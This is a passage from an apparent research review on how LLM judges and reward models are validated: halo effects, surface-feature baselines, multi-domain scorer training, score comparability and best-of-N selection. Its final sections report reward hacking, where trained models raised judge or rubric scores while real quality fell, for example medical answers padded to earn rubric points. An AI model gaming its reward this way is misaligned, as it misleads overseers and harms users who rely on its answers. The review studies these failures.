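The most thorough attempt to answer this is a pre-registered audit by Sunkavalli (2026), *LLM Judges as Raters*. Twelve language models rated 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on five competencies, and eleven of them also rated 1,400 English essays. The study measures halo in three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts each rating from the essay's overall ability, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency.
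2. Subtract the predicted rating from the actual one.
3. Calculate the correlations between these remainders across competencies and average them.

The result, called the residual halo, averaged 0.264 on the Portuguese essays and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The correlations between the original ratings were much higher (0.48 to 0.79), but Sunkavalli attributes most of that to real differences in the writers' ability.

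The planned comparison used trained human raters of English essays, whose average residual halo was 0.148. The judges exceeded this by slightly more than the 0.10 margin set in advance. But the comparison mixed two languages and two sets of criteria, so Sunkavalli had the judges rate the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters. This time the judges showed less residual halo than the humans.

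| English essay set | Judges' residual halo | Two human raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No language-model judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that language models show more halo than trained people, but considers the question open until someone runs a pre-registered comparison on matched material. The matched check was not in the original plan, and Sunkavalli admits that a different first result might not have prompted it.

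The statistic is also a problem because it depends on whose ratings the model includes. The same human raters had a residual halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only human ratings, but 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges. A likely reason is that eleven judges outweigh two people in the estimate of each essay's ability. If a human rater likes an essay more than the judges do, that rater's remainders will be positive on every trait, even if the rater assessed each trait carefully. Part of the human halo in the table may therefore be disagreement with language models.

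A simpler experiment gives better evidence that some halo exists. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges rate each competency in a separate call instead of all five at once. Residual halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays were the same, so real differences in ability can't explain the drop. Feuer and colleagues found that a similar change on Arena-Hard Auto altered the scores considerably but largely preserved the ranking of models. Separate calls may therefore matter more for feedback on particular qualities than for ranking systems of very different ability.

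### Changing one quality at a time

Editing the work can separate explanations that correlations can't. If an edit makes a story clearer but no more original, the clarity rating should rise and the originality rating should stay the same, whereas a halo effect would raise both. If the scorer responds to length, padding the story without improving it would change the ratings.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran experiments of this kind for one quality, whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Some edits broadened a claim, for example by extending a finding from one river basin to all basins. Others strengthened it, for example by deleting "may". A control group of edits changed only format, tone or word order. Three human annotators labelled the edits, and the main results include only edits whose effect a majority confirmed.

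Seven judges graded the sentences, and the researchers set a cut-off on each judge's grades to turn them into verdicts. The study reports two averages:

S = share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged = 0.945

R = share of relevant edits that change the verdict = 0.319

A judge that gave every sentence the same verdict would have a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0, so consistency under irrelevant edits is no evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure.

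The high S partly reflects the design, because Chen and colleagues chose cut-offs that kept it at 0.90 or above. A judge could also lower its grade in response to an edit without crossing the cut-off. Relevant edits changed the judges' verdicts only 31.9% of the time, though this was about six times the rate for irrelevant edits (5.5%). R ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the judges were small, inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better.

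The judges noticed broader claims more often (38.3%) than stronger ones (26.2%), and deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21.0% of the time. The human annotators agreed about equally well on both kinds of edit. A single accuracy figure would hide the gap in the judges' results. The experiment does not measure halo because the judges rated only one quality, but the same method would work with two.

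### What agreement with human labels shows

Developers usually validate a scorer by how often it agrees with human labels. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on length, punctuation, formatting and short character sequences to see how high a score surface features alone could achieve. The predictors got 54.7% of pairs right on RM-Bench, 62.4% on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% on human votes from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots. They report this as 55% to 67% across five public sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single responses and no figure for pairs.

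RewardBench's designers limited the length of the better answers to try to prevent a simple preference for length from succeeding. The better answer ended up shorter more often than longer, so always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench held up best, probably because it compares answers across three deliberately different levels of style.

These predictors had an advantage over an ordinary judge because they learned from other labels in the same dataset. When the researchers could test a predictor on a different dataset, it did much worse, so part of what it had learned was specific to one dataset. The MT-Bench result is also ambiguous, because the voters may have preferred longer or better-formatted answers, or the answers that were better in other ways may also have tended to differ in length or formatting.

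Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the room a label set leaves for real judgement:

validation power = human agreement − accuracy of the best surface predictor

If people agree with each other on 80% of pairs and a predictor that uses only surface features gets 67%, that leaves only 13 points for evidence that a scorer uses more than those features.

Current judges do exceed this baseline. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, which agreed with the labels on average about 83% of the time on MT-Bench and 91% on RewardBench. A rough comparison of the two studies suggests that surface features alone could achieve about half of the judges' advantage over guessing on MT-Bench and 30% on RewardBench. Agreement with human labels is therefore still evidence, but much weaker evidence than the raw percentage suggests, and it doesn't show which quality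 the scorer responded to.

Length may not explain much of the judges' behaviour. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found correlations of at most about 0.01 between the difference in length and the verdict. Formatting or wording could still influence the judges.

They also argue that raw agreement overstates performance because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

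On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of any judge, but it was only 0.511, even though its agreement was 84.9%. If both figures described the same pairs, chance agreement would be about 69%, which is implausibly high for labels that the paper describes as balanced across the two answers and ties. The agreement figure excludes ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so the gap between the figures isn't only a correction for chance.

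Repeating a test does not validate it either. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had test–retest reliability above 0.95, yet they strongly favoured answers in one position. Qwen's choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split, even though it received every pair in both orders.

A judge's rank on one benchmark also poorly predicted its rank on another. More than half of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. The largest move in the paper's results was 15 places, by Llama 3.3 70B, which came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, although the abstract gives the largest move as 14. Some of this movement is noise, because the judges' MT-Bench scores were so close that tiny differences changed the order.

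Noise is unlikely to explain the largest differences. Llama agreed with 84.1% of the labels on MT-Bench and 66.4% on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 agreed with 82.8% and 86.8%. The benchmarks differ in criterion as well as material, since MT-Bench's labels record experts' preferences and JudgeBench's record whether an answer is objectively correct. A developer who chose between these two judges by their MT-Bench scores would have picked Llama, which was 20 percentage points less accurate at recognising correct answers.

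## Can one scorer be trained to serve many domains?

A developer who needs scores in several domains could use a different judge for each, but a single scorer would be simpler to run. Researchers have tried to build one in several ways, each with different assumptions about quality. Training on many domains at once should help most if the domains share a standard. Merging specialist scorers requires only that one model can hold several standards and apply the right one. Writing out the criteria for each task assumes that a person or a model can put the standard into words.

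### Training on many domains at once

In one of the clearest comparisons, *X-AQA*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a model to assess from video how well people perform physical actions, such as dives, squats and surgical stitches. Its 40,163 training examples came from 22 datasets in four domains: competitive sport, fitness, rehabilitation and general skills. They also trained four specialist models, one per domain, and tested all the models on datasets that none had trained on. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores.

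| Model | Datasets used in training | Unseen datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, before training | 0.218 | 0.063 |
| Four single-domain specialists | 0.598 | 0.107 |
| One model trained on all four domains | 0.607 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no special training | 0.321 | 0.315 |

Joint training more than doubled the correlation on unseen datasets, but it was still very low. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the joint model's correlation of 0.244 means it orders about 58% of pairs correctly, compared with 54% for the specialists and 50% for guessing. Two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did better without any of this training. On the unseen rehabilitation dataset, the joint model's correlations for five exercises ranged from 0.18 to 0.50, while a model trained on that dataset reached 0.54 to 0.76.

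The unseen datasets also belong to the same four domains as the training data, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to a new domain. Only two of these datasets, on rehabilitation exercises and surgical skill, have the numerical scores needed to compute these correlations. The joint model also saw about four times as many different examples as the average specialist, so the gain may come from more data rather than a wider range of domains. Ding and colleagues did rule out longer training as the cause. When the specialists repeated their own data for as many steps as the joint model took, their correlation on unseen datasets fell to 0.093.

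### Merging specialists into one model

Joint training did no visible harm on the datasets it covered, but it can when domains make conflicting demands, as helpfulness and harmlessness do. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, studied the problem in generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before choosing one. They explain the interference with a standard approximation. For a model that trains on maths and safety together, one training step changes the maths loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by about:

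−η × (p₁ × |g₁|² + p₂ × g₁·g₂)

Here η is the size of the step, p₁ and p₂ are the weights on maths and safety, and g₁ and g₂ are their gradients, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. The first term always lowers the maths loss, but the second raises it if the two gradients point in opposing directions. With equal weights and gradients of (1, 0) for maths and (−2, 1) for safety, the maths loss rises by 0.5η while the safety loss falls by 1.5η. The combined loss falls, so training continues in this direction even though the model is getting worse at maths.

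When Su and colleagues added code to maths training data, accuracy on RewardBench's maths questions fell from 96.4% to 94.0%. Adding safety data as well lowered it to 92.6%. Accuracy on code rose at each step, so mixing domains isn't always harmful. Averaged over four benchmarks, adding code slightly improved maths accuracy, and only adding safety lowered it. The drops fit the gradient explanation but don't prove it, because each added domain also reduces the share of maths in the training data.

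Their second complaint about mixed training is that it rewards only the final verdict. A careful critique and a careless one that reach the same verdict earn the same reward, so the model gets little guidance on how to judge each kind of work. RM-OPD tries to fix both problems in stages:

1. Train a separate specialist on each of maths, code and safety, with a reward for correct verdicts, and then freeze all three.
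2. Start a student from the same base model and have it write its own critique of a pair of responses.
3. Send the critique to the specialist for that domain, which calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal is log q − log p, where q is the specialist's probability for the token and p is the student's. A positive value makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.
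4. Rescale the signals so that the three domains count equally. Critiques of maths are long and would otherwise supply 63% of the tokens.

The specialists also receive written criteria for their domain when they assess the student's critique. The maths criteria, for example, include solving the problem before comparing the answers. The student is never given these criteria, so it must learn to apply them unprompted. Adding them raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, though the critiques also became about a quarter longer.

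Across 16 tests in the three training domains, the merged model beat ordinary mixed training by 3.3 points with one base model and 4.0 with another. It scored slightly higher than the specialists with the first (76.1% against 75.1%) and lower with the second (75.4% against 77.4%). One model can therefore apply several standards with little loss, at least at the 7-billion-parameter scale tested.

Outside the training domains, the merged model did not always beat the model from mixed training. On chat questions from RM-Bench, the merged model scored 61.0%, the base model 59.4% and the mixed-training model 58.1%. On creative writing from another benchmark, RMB, the merged model picked the best of several responses 52.3% of the time, 5.3 points more than the mixed-training model. But when choosing between two pieces of creative writing, the merged model scored 65.0% and the mixed-training model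 67.7%.

The best-of-several score counts a group as correct only if the preferred response beats every rival. With two rivals, tossing a coin for each comparison would get 25% of groups right, so 52.3% is well above chance. The two measures can also disagree because, for the same number of errors, a scorer gets more groups entirely right when its errors cluster in a few groups. But a gain on one measure and a loss on the other is weak evidence that merging helps with fiction. The method has no specialist for fiction, and adding one would require preference data from that domain, which a developer hoping for transfer doesn't have.

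### Writing the criteria for each task

Written criteria need fewer labels, or none. *ADARUBRIC* (Liang Ding, 2026) uses a language model to write a rubric from a task description. The rubric usually has five qualities, each with a weight and a description of what earns each score from 1 to 5. For software repair, the qualities included understanding the issue, writing correct code and keeping the change small. A judge then rates each step of an AI agent's work on each quality, along with how relevant the step is to that quality. AdaRubric combines these ratings into one score per quality and takes a weighted average. It can also reject work that scores below a minimum on any quality, since a high average can hide a serious failure.

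On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, scores from a generic rubric correlated at 0.51 with human ratings. A hand-written template for the domain reached 0.65, and the rubrics AdaRubric generated for the task reached 0.72 to 0.79, depending on how it combined its own ratings.

The transfer test trained new agents on preference pairs built from AdaRubric's ratings of agents' work on one benchmark. The new agents then attempted tasks from either the same benchmark or a different one. ToolBench, the other benchmark, has tasks that require calling a series of software tools. The table compares these agents' success rates with those of agents trained on ratings from Prometheus, a judge with a fixed rubric.

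| Pairs from → agent tested on | AdaRubric | Prometheus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ToolBench → ToolBench | 37.8% | 29.3% |
| WebArena → ToolBench | 31.2% | 21.4% |
| WebArena → WebArena | 27.8% | 21.0% |
| ToolBench → WebArena | 24.6% | 18.3% |

Without this training, the agent succeeded on 18.4% of ToolBench tasks and 12.3% of WebArena tasks. Agents trained on AdaRubric's pairs from the other benchmark therefore kept about two thirds of the improvement on ToolBench and four fifths on WebArena. They even beat the agents that Prometheus trained on the target benchmark, although by only 1.9 points on ToolBench. (One passage in the paper suggests a much larger lead because it gives 21.4% as Prometheus's result for training and testing on ToolBench.)

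However, only the agents moved to a new benchmark in this test. The scorer rated work only on the original benchmark, using a rubric written for that benchmark, so the agents may simply have learned habits that help with any multi-step task. The software-repair result is better evidence about the scorer. With a rubric generated from the task description, its scores had a correlation of 0.77 with whether the repair worked. Unlike writing a poem, all of these tasks have a fairly clear definition of success.

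### When written criteria make a scorer worse

Generated rubrics can also make a judge less accurate. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-8B judge responses in RewardBench 2 with and without a rubric that it wrote for each question. The rubrics lowered its accuracy from 57.0% to 50.6%. With rubrics from a model trained to write them, its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 51.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger judge, gained only 0.4 points from its own rubrics. In a sample of failures, the most common faults were missing criteria (34%) and criteria that were rigid or irrelevant (24%). The researchers attribute the problem to writing the rubric before seeing the responses, when the model can't know which differences will matter.

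Their alternative, Eval-Skill, writes one set of instructions per domain and reuses it. A strong language model studies the judge's verdicts on 100 labelled cases and drafts five procedures for comparing responses. Eval-Skill tests them on the same cases, keeps the best two, and adds a third that combines them. The strong model then adds more specific principles to each, and the version that does best on those cases goes into the judge's prompt. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 to 70.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 68.3% to 86.8%. The labelled cases came from the same benchmark as the test, so the instructions may partly describe how that benchmark was labelled.

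Yue and colleagues also tried using one domain's instructions in another. The table shows part of the transfer matrix, as the relative change in Qwen3-8B's accuracy compared with using no instructions.

| Tested on | Factuality instructions | Staying-on-topic instructions | RM-Bench chat instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | +23.2% | −21.3% | +13.8% |
| Staying on topic | −7.7% | +8.3% | −9.7% |
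| RM-Bench chat | +11.1% | −5.4% | +11.1% |

The instructions for staying on topic lowered accuracy on factuality from 52% to about 41%. Across five kinds of chat, instructions from another domain lowered accuracy in 13 of 20 pairings. Across three sets of maths and reasoning questions, they raised it in all six pairings. This is probably because standards differ more between kinds of chat than between these sets of questions, since checking each step is good advice for almost any maths problem.

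A single set of instructions covering general knowledge, reasoning, maths and code helped stronger judges but not Qwen3-8B or the smaller Qwen3-4B. The judge had to follow different procedures for different kinds of question, and Yue and colleagues think the weaker models couldn't keep track of them.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem of order by having the reward model write the criteria after reading both responses. The model lists the differences, separates those that matter from those that don't (usually length and formatting), turns the important ones into criteria, and judges the responses by them. In each row, the next table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with the best of the other models listed in the paper, which is a different model in nearly every row.

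| Domain | RightDiff | Best other model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench: ordinary chat | 89.4% | 99.2% |
| RewardBench: hard chat | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| RewardBench: safety | 86.0% | 92.8% |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| RM-Bench: chat | 73.1% | 69.8% |
| RM-Bench: maths | 75.9% | 86.4% |
| RM-Bench: code | 63.2% | 66.6% |
| RM-Bench: safety | 92.4% | 92.6% |

RightDiff has the highest average over the two benchmarks, 81.1% against 79.6% for GPT-4o, but it leads in only two of the eight domains, both chat tests in which the worse response can look attractive. In maths and reasoning it trails by more than 10 points, perhaps because those questions depend more on finding the right answer than on choosing the right criteria. The commercial judges in the comparison date from 2024, so RightDiff's lead over them is weak evidence of how it would compare with current models.

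The experiments also show that a scorer can write sensible-looking criteria without relying on them. When Chen, Huang and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, 21.6% of the model's judgements were right but rested on reasons that didn't match the reference reasons. Also rewarding matching reasons cut this to 5.1%. The verdict-only version improved on RewardBench but got worse on RM-Bench, as one would expect if it had learned shortcuts. However, a language model wrote the reference reasons, so matching them isn't quite the same as judging for human reasons.

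### A fixed direction or a stated criterion

The claim that one direction ranks work well in every domain is different from the claim that a scorer can apply whatever criterion it receives. In the notation used earlier, the two kinds of scorer are:

fixed standard: r = w·h(work)

stated criterion: r = w·h(work, criterion)

Both kinds of scorer can use the same w throughout. In the second kind, the criterion changes the activations, so the same poem can score high for clarity and low for originality. This scorer could therefore score correctly under two conflicting standards, and w would then represent something like "meets the stated criterion".

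To support the first claim, a researcher has to leave a whole domain out of training, freeze the scorer, and test it on that domain without supplying criteria or labels. The result should come close to the in-domain ceiling. The video study doesn't meet this standard because its unseen datasets came from familiar domains and most of its prompts included criteria. RM-OPD's creative-writing test uses a domain with no specialist, but its results were mixed.

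Testing the second claim requires keeping the work the same and changing the criterion. Zhou and Li's benchmark does this, and even the best scorers it tested were unreliable. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a harsher test by reversing the meaning of medical rubrics while leaving the responses unchanged. Their judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one set of responses and 32.2% for another. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, because a response that never mentions surgery fails both "recommends surgery" and "advises against surgery".

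Yue and colleagues' transfer matrix is encouraging because it strongly suggests that the judge uses its instructions. Giving it the wrong ones lowered its accuracy by a fifth.

The criteria in such a test should also be new to the scorer. *RewardAnything* (2025) trains a reward model to rank responses by a written principle, and aims for it to follow principles it wasn't trained on. *RLBFF* (2025) provides a test of qualities beyond correctness, such as clarity, and keeps only labels on which all three annotators agreed.

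Even a scorer that follows every criterion will rank work badly if the criteria leave out what people value, as they often do for fiction. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) applies strict rules first, then uses looser principles to break ties. The rules left 41–42% of pairs tied, and on those the principles picked the preferred response only 58–59% of the time. Testing a scorer that reads criteria therefore requires two sets of labels, one from people who apply the written criterion and one from people who say which piece is better. If the scorer matches the first set but not the second, the criterion needs rewriting and the scorer may be fine.

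## If a scorer ranks well in a new domain, can its scores be compared or optimised?

Most tests of scorers check only ranking. A scorer can pass them in a new domain and still be unfit for the more demanding tasks of comparing work from different domains and training a model to score higher.

### Same structure, same units, same zero point

Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare questionnaire scores between countries. Their condition for a fair comparison is measurement invariance. As Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, explain, the relation between people's answers and the underlying trait must not depend on which group they belong to. For a scorer, the groups are domains and the trait is quality. In a simple model, the score in domain d is:

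score = a(d) + b(d) × quality + noise

Comparing scores between two domains then requires three things:

- **Same structure.** The score has to reflect the same quality in both domains. If it tracks correctness in code and fluency in poems, no conversion will make the scores comparable. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* likewise rules out comparing groups in which a questionnaire measures different things.
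- **Same units.** If b is equal, an extra point stands for the same improvement in both domains. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* calls this metric invariance.
- **Same zero point.** If a is also equal, equally good pieces get the same score on average. Without this, according to *Working Adults' Intentions to Participate in Microlearning*, one group's ratings can be systematically higher or lower.

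Van De Schoot and colleagues report that exact invariance rarely holds. In one study, researchers could not compare soldiers' stress symptoms before and after deployment because the relationship between symptoms and answers had changed.

Good ranking within a domain requires only that b is positive and the noise is small, so a can take any value. Bradley–Terry training on answers to the same prompt doesn't determine a either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of value.

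Suppose a scorer ranks perfectly within code and within poems, but code scores average 3 and poem scores average 1. Scores in each domain follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and people who know both fields consider the two collections equally good. A threshold of 2 then keeps 84% of the code and 16% of the poems. A random piece of code outscores a random poem 92% of the time, although the poem is better in half of all such pairs. The scorer orders 58% of these mixed pairs correctly, compared with 100% of pairs within each domain.

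A small offset can be harmless. If code averaged only 0.1 points more than poems, a threshold at the poems' average would keep 54% of the code and 50% of the poems, a difference most developers could accept.

A study of counselling shows that a scorer's rankings can transfer to a new domain even without a common scale. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) used three collections of simulated conversations, 195 in total, about tick bites, vaccination and school matters. Four small language models rated each conversation on qualities such as empathy, and a regression combined these ratings with measures of voice and expression to predict an expert's overall rating. When the regression was trained on two collections, its rank correlation with the expert ratings in the third averaged 0.533. Training within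 the third collection gave 0.420, probably in part because each collection has only 53 to 85 conversations.

Hallmen and André note that a judge's "3" marks a different level of quality in a medical consultation than in a conversation with a parent. They therefore rescaled the ratings from each training collection to the same average and spread. They also calculated the correlation separately for each collection, because pooling them would reward a model for recognising the collection. The result is good evidence that the ranking transfers, but it can't show that a predicted 4 means the same thing everywhere. The rescaling also erases any real difference in average quality between domains.

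### What anchor items can repair

To put domains on a common scale, a developer can use anchor items, which are pieces from each domain that people rate on one shared scale. Suppose code that editors rate 5 and 7 out of ten gets scores of 3 and 4, while poems with the same ratings get scores of 1 and 2. A two-point difference in rating corresponds to a one-point difference in score in both domains, so the developer can align the scores by subtracting 2 from every code score. If the poem rated 7 had scored only 1.5, the developer would also need to double the spread of the poem scores.

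In essay grading, Sunkavalli found that the average scores of twelve language-model judges differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Calibrating against 30 to 100 essays with human scores removed most of the error that calibration could remove. In the worst case, the share of false fails at a pass mark dropped from 56% to 10%. The experiment varied the judge and not the kind of work, but correcting for a domain uses the same arithmetic. Anchors need rescoring after a model update, since one new version shifted scores by 133 points.

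Anchors can't correct how a scorer ranks work within a domain, because adding a constant or stretching the scale leaves the order unchanged. In Sunkavalli's experiment, the judges still disagreed about individual essays after calibration. Anchors also can't help if the score measures different things in the two domains. One correction for all poems will fail if the scorer treats haiku and epics differently.

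They also depend on people being able to compare the domains. If editors can't say whether a sonnet is as good as a sorting function, their ratings won't reveal a common scale, and the anchors will instead record a decision about how much of each kind of work the developer wants. The same limit applies to training on such comparisons. Sun and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model allows comparisons between answers to different prompts, and show that these can improve the labels if scores follow a bell curve, but their analysis assumes people can make such comparisons meaningfully.

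Some developers avoid comparing scores across domains by ranking only within each domain. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes sorting web pages for language-model training into 24 topics, choosing how much of each topic to include, and then favouring the higher-quality pages within each. Applying a single filter to the whole web sets the mix implicitly. *Organize the Web* (2025) found that quality filters select more from some topics and formats than others. For one filter, picking pages at random in the same mix of topics and formats recovered 84% of the filter's benefit on average. Favouring certain domains can therefore be useful, but a developer may prefer to choose the mix deliberately.

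### Choosing the best of several answers

To choose among answers to one prompt, a scorer must distinguish candidates that may be close in quality, but its scores don't need a common zero point. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four serious answers from Llama models, which GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100. The reference was a quality label that came with each answer in the dataset.

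The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks)

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Correlation over all answers | 0.47 |
| Correlation among answers to the same prompt | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers with tied scores | 67% |
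| Best answer chosen (guessing gives about 25%) | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

The overall correlation is higher because it mixes two kinds of agreement. The judge and the reference may agree that the answers to one prompt are better on average than the answers to another, or they may agree about which answer to a given prompt is best. Only the latter helps with selection. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.53 between the prompt averages, and the overall correlation splits as follows:

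√(0.74 × 0.81) × 0.53 + √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.41 + 0.06 = 0.47

A judge whose scores varied at random within each prompt could therefore still reach 0.41.

Mixing domains can inflate a correlation in the same way. Suppose people and a scorer both rate code 2 points higher than poems on average, and both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1 within each domain. Even if the scorer ranked items at random within each domain, its scores would have a correlation of 0.5 with the human ratings over an equal mix of the two.

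Ties make selection even harder. GPT-5 gave only about 20 different scores, so close candidates often got the same one. In Landesberg's example, four answers have quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the expected quality of its pick is 0.74, the same as picking at random.

Rescaling the scores doesn't solve this. Across five judges, a correction that preserved the order raised the overall correlation by about 23% but left recovery almost unchanged. Asking the judge to compare answers directly gave mixed results. On 7,000 pairs, it raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of them included a deliberately bad answer. In a small test that made every possible comparison among four candidates, direct comparison lowered recovery for both judges.

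Some judges are much better than others at selecting answers. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and recovered 69.4% of the possible improvement, while Llama 3.3 70B recovered 18.6%. All five judges had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. This gap also appeared on mathematics problems, where recovery was 30%, but it was smaller because most of the variation in correctness was between answers to the same problem.

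Landesberg did not compare scorers inside and outside their training domains, so the study doesn't show how much a change of domain worsens selection. In the study, adding the deliberately bad answers raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, without making the judge any better at separating good answers. A scorer for fiction should therefore be tested on several competent drafts written for the same brief. Results on human-written work support the same test, because selection regret can be large even when the gap in AUROC is small.

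### Why training finds a scorer's mistakes

Validation tests the scorer on existing work, but training a model against the scorer changes what the model writes. If the scorer overrates some feature, the model can raise its score by producing more of that feature than any validation example had.

The earlier example of clarity and explicitness shows how this happens. The helpfulness scorer had weights of (1, 3) and the poetry editor had weights of (1, −3), but they agreed on about 81% of pairs because the poems hardly varied in explicitness. If training moves the poems in the direction that raises the score fastest, by 0.1 in clarity and 0.3 in explicitness, their average explicitness shifts by three standard deviations, since the standard deviation among the validation poems was 0.1. The score rises by 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, while the editor's rating changes by 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

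Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied this in creative writing. They needed a reference that could rate thousands of new stories, so they trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories, with votes determining the preferred one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges to imitate it, and used these to train story-writing models in a loop:

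1. The model writes two stories for the same prompt.
2. A small judge picks the better one, after seeing the pair in both orders.
3. The model learns from that choice through direct preference optimisation.
4. The updated model writes new stories, and the process repeats.

Some of the small judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often on existing stories at every size tested. But training with the verdict-only judges produced better writers in seven of eight matched settings, as rated by the reference judge. Their average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, which means winning about 67% of comparisons. Accuracy also failed to predict the better writer between two versions of the same reasoning judge, where training with the version that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than training with a later version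 that had 82.3%.

Longer training could also do harm. Between steps 320 and 460, one writer's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are separate, so only the directions can be compared. On the reference scale, the fall means the earlier version would beat the later one about 85% of the time.

We can't be sure readers would agree, because the reference judge is itself a learned model. It also gives only verdicts, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues used another model to compare the best writers from two of the settings, it chose the one trained by a verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods.

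A high rating can also hide an obvious flaw. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best writer trained by a verdict-only judge had the same opening line. A judge that sees only one pair at a time has little chance of detecting this repetition.

All the small judges were trained on stories like those they were used to improve, so these failures happened without a change of domain. A scorer trained on helpfulness would make additional errors on fiction. Raychev and colleagues did not test that, and their main results cover only creative writing.

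### When a higher score means a worse answer

Optimising a score can make answers worse even when the score is based on written criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a judge checked medical answers against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of those met. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on this reward raised its score on criteria of this kind from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians, which assess whether the answer suits the patient's situation. A language model applied both sets of criteria, and its agreement with physicians was close to that of an average physician (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

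The weighted sum lets a model make up for a serious omission with many easy points. Before any training, the researchers edited answers and measured the change in reward. Naming one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

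Making the answers 42% shorter left the physicians' score at 27.1, so length alone wasn't the cause. Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, raised the score to 34.9. Rewriting each group as one broader requirement, with a condition that would make the answer fail, raised it to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's score.

The researchers repeated the experiment in three other domains, training a separate model on each domain's criteria. They then judged all the models by four general standards: answering the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, leaving out unhelpful material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. Two judges also compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing any criteria. The table leaves out ties and pairs on which a judge's verdict changed with the order of the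 answers.

| Domain | Change in appropriateness score | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The same way of calculating a reward therefore worsened results in medicine and improved them in writing, at least by these measures. A successful trial in writing would have been a poor guide to medicine. Science questions also had about 7.5 criteria each, compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, so the kind of work may not be the only cause of the difference.

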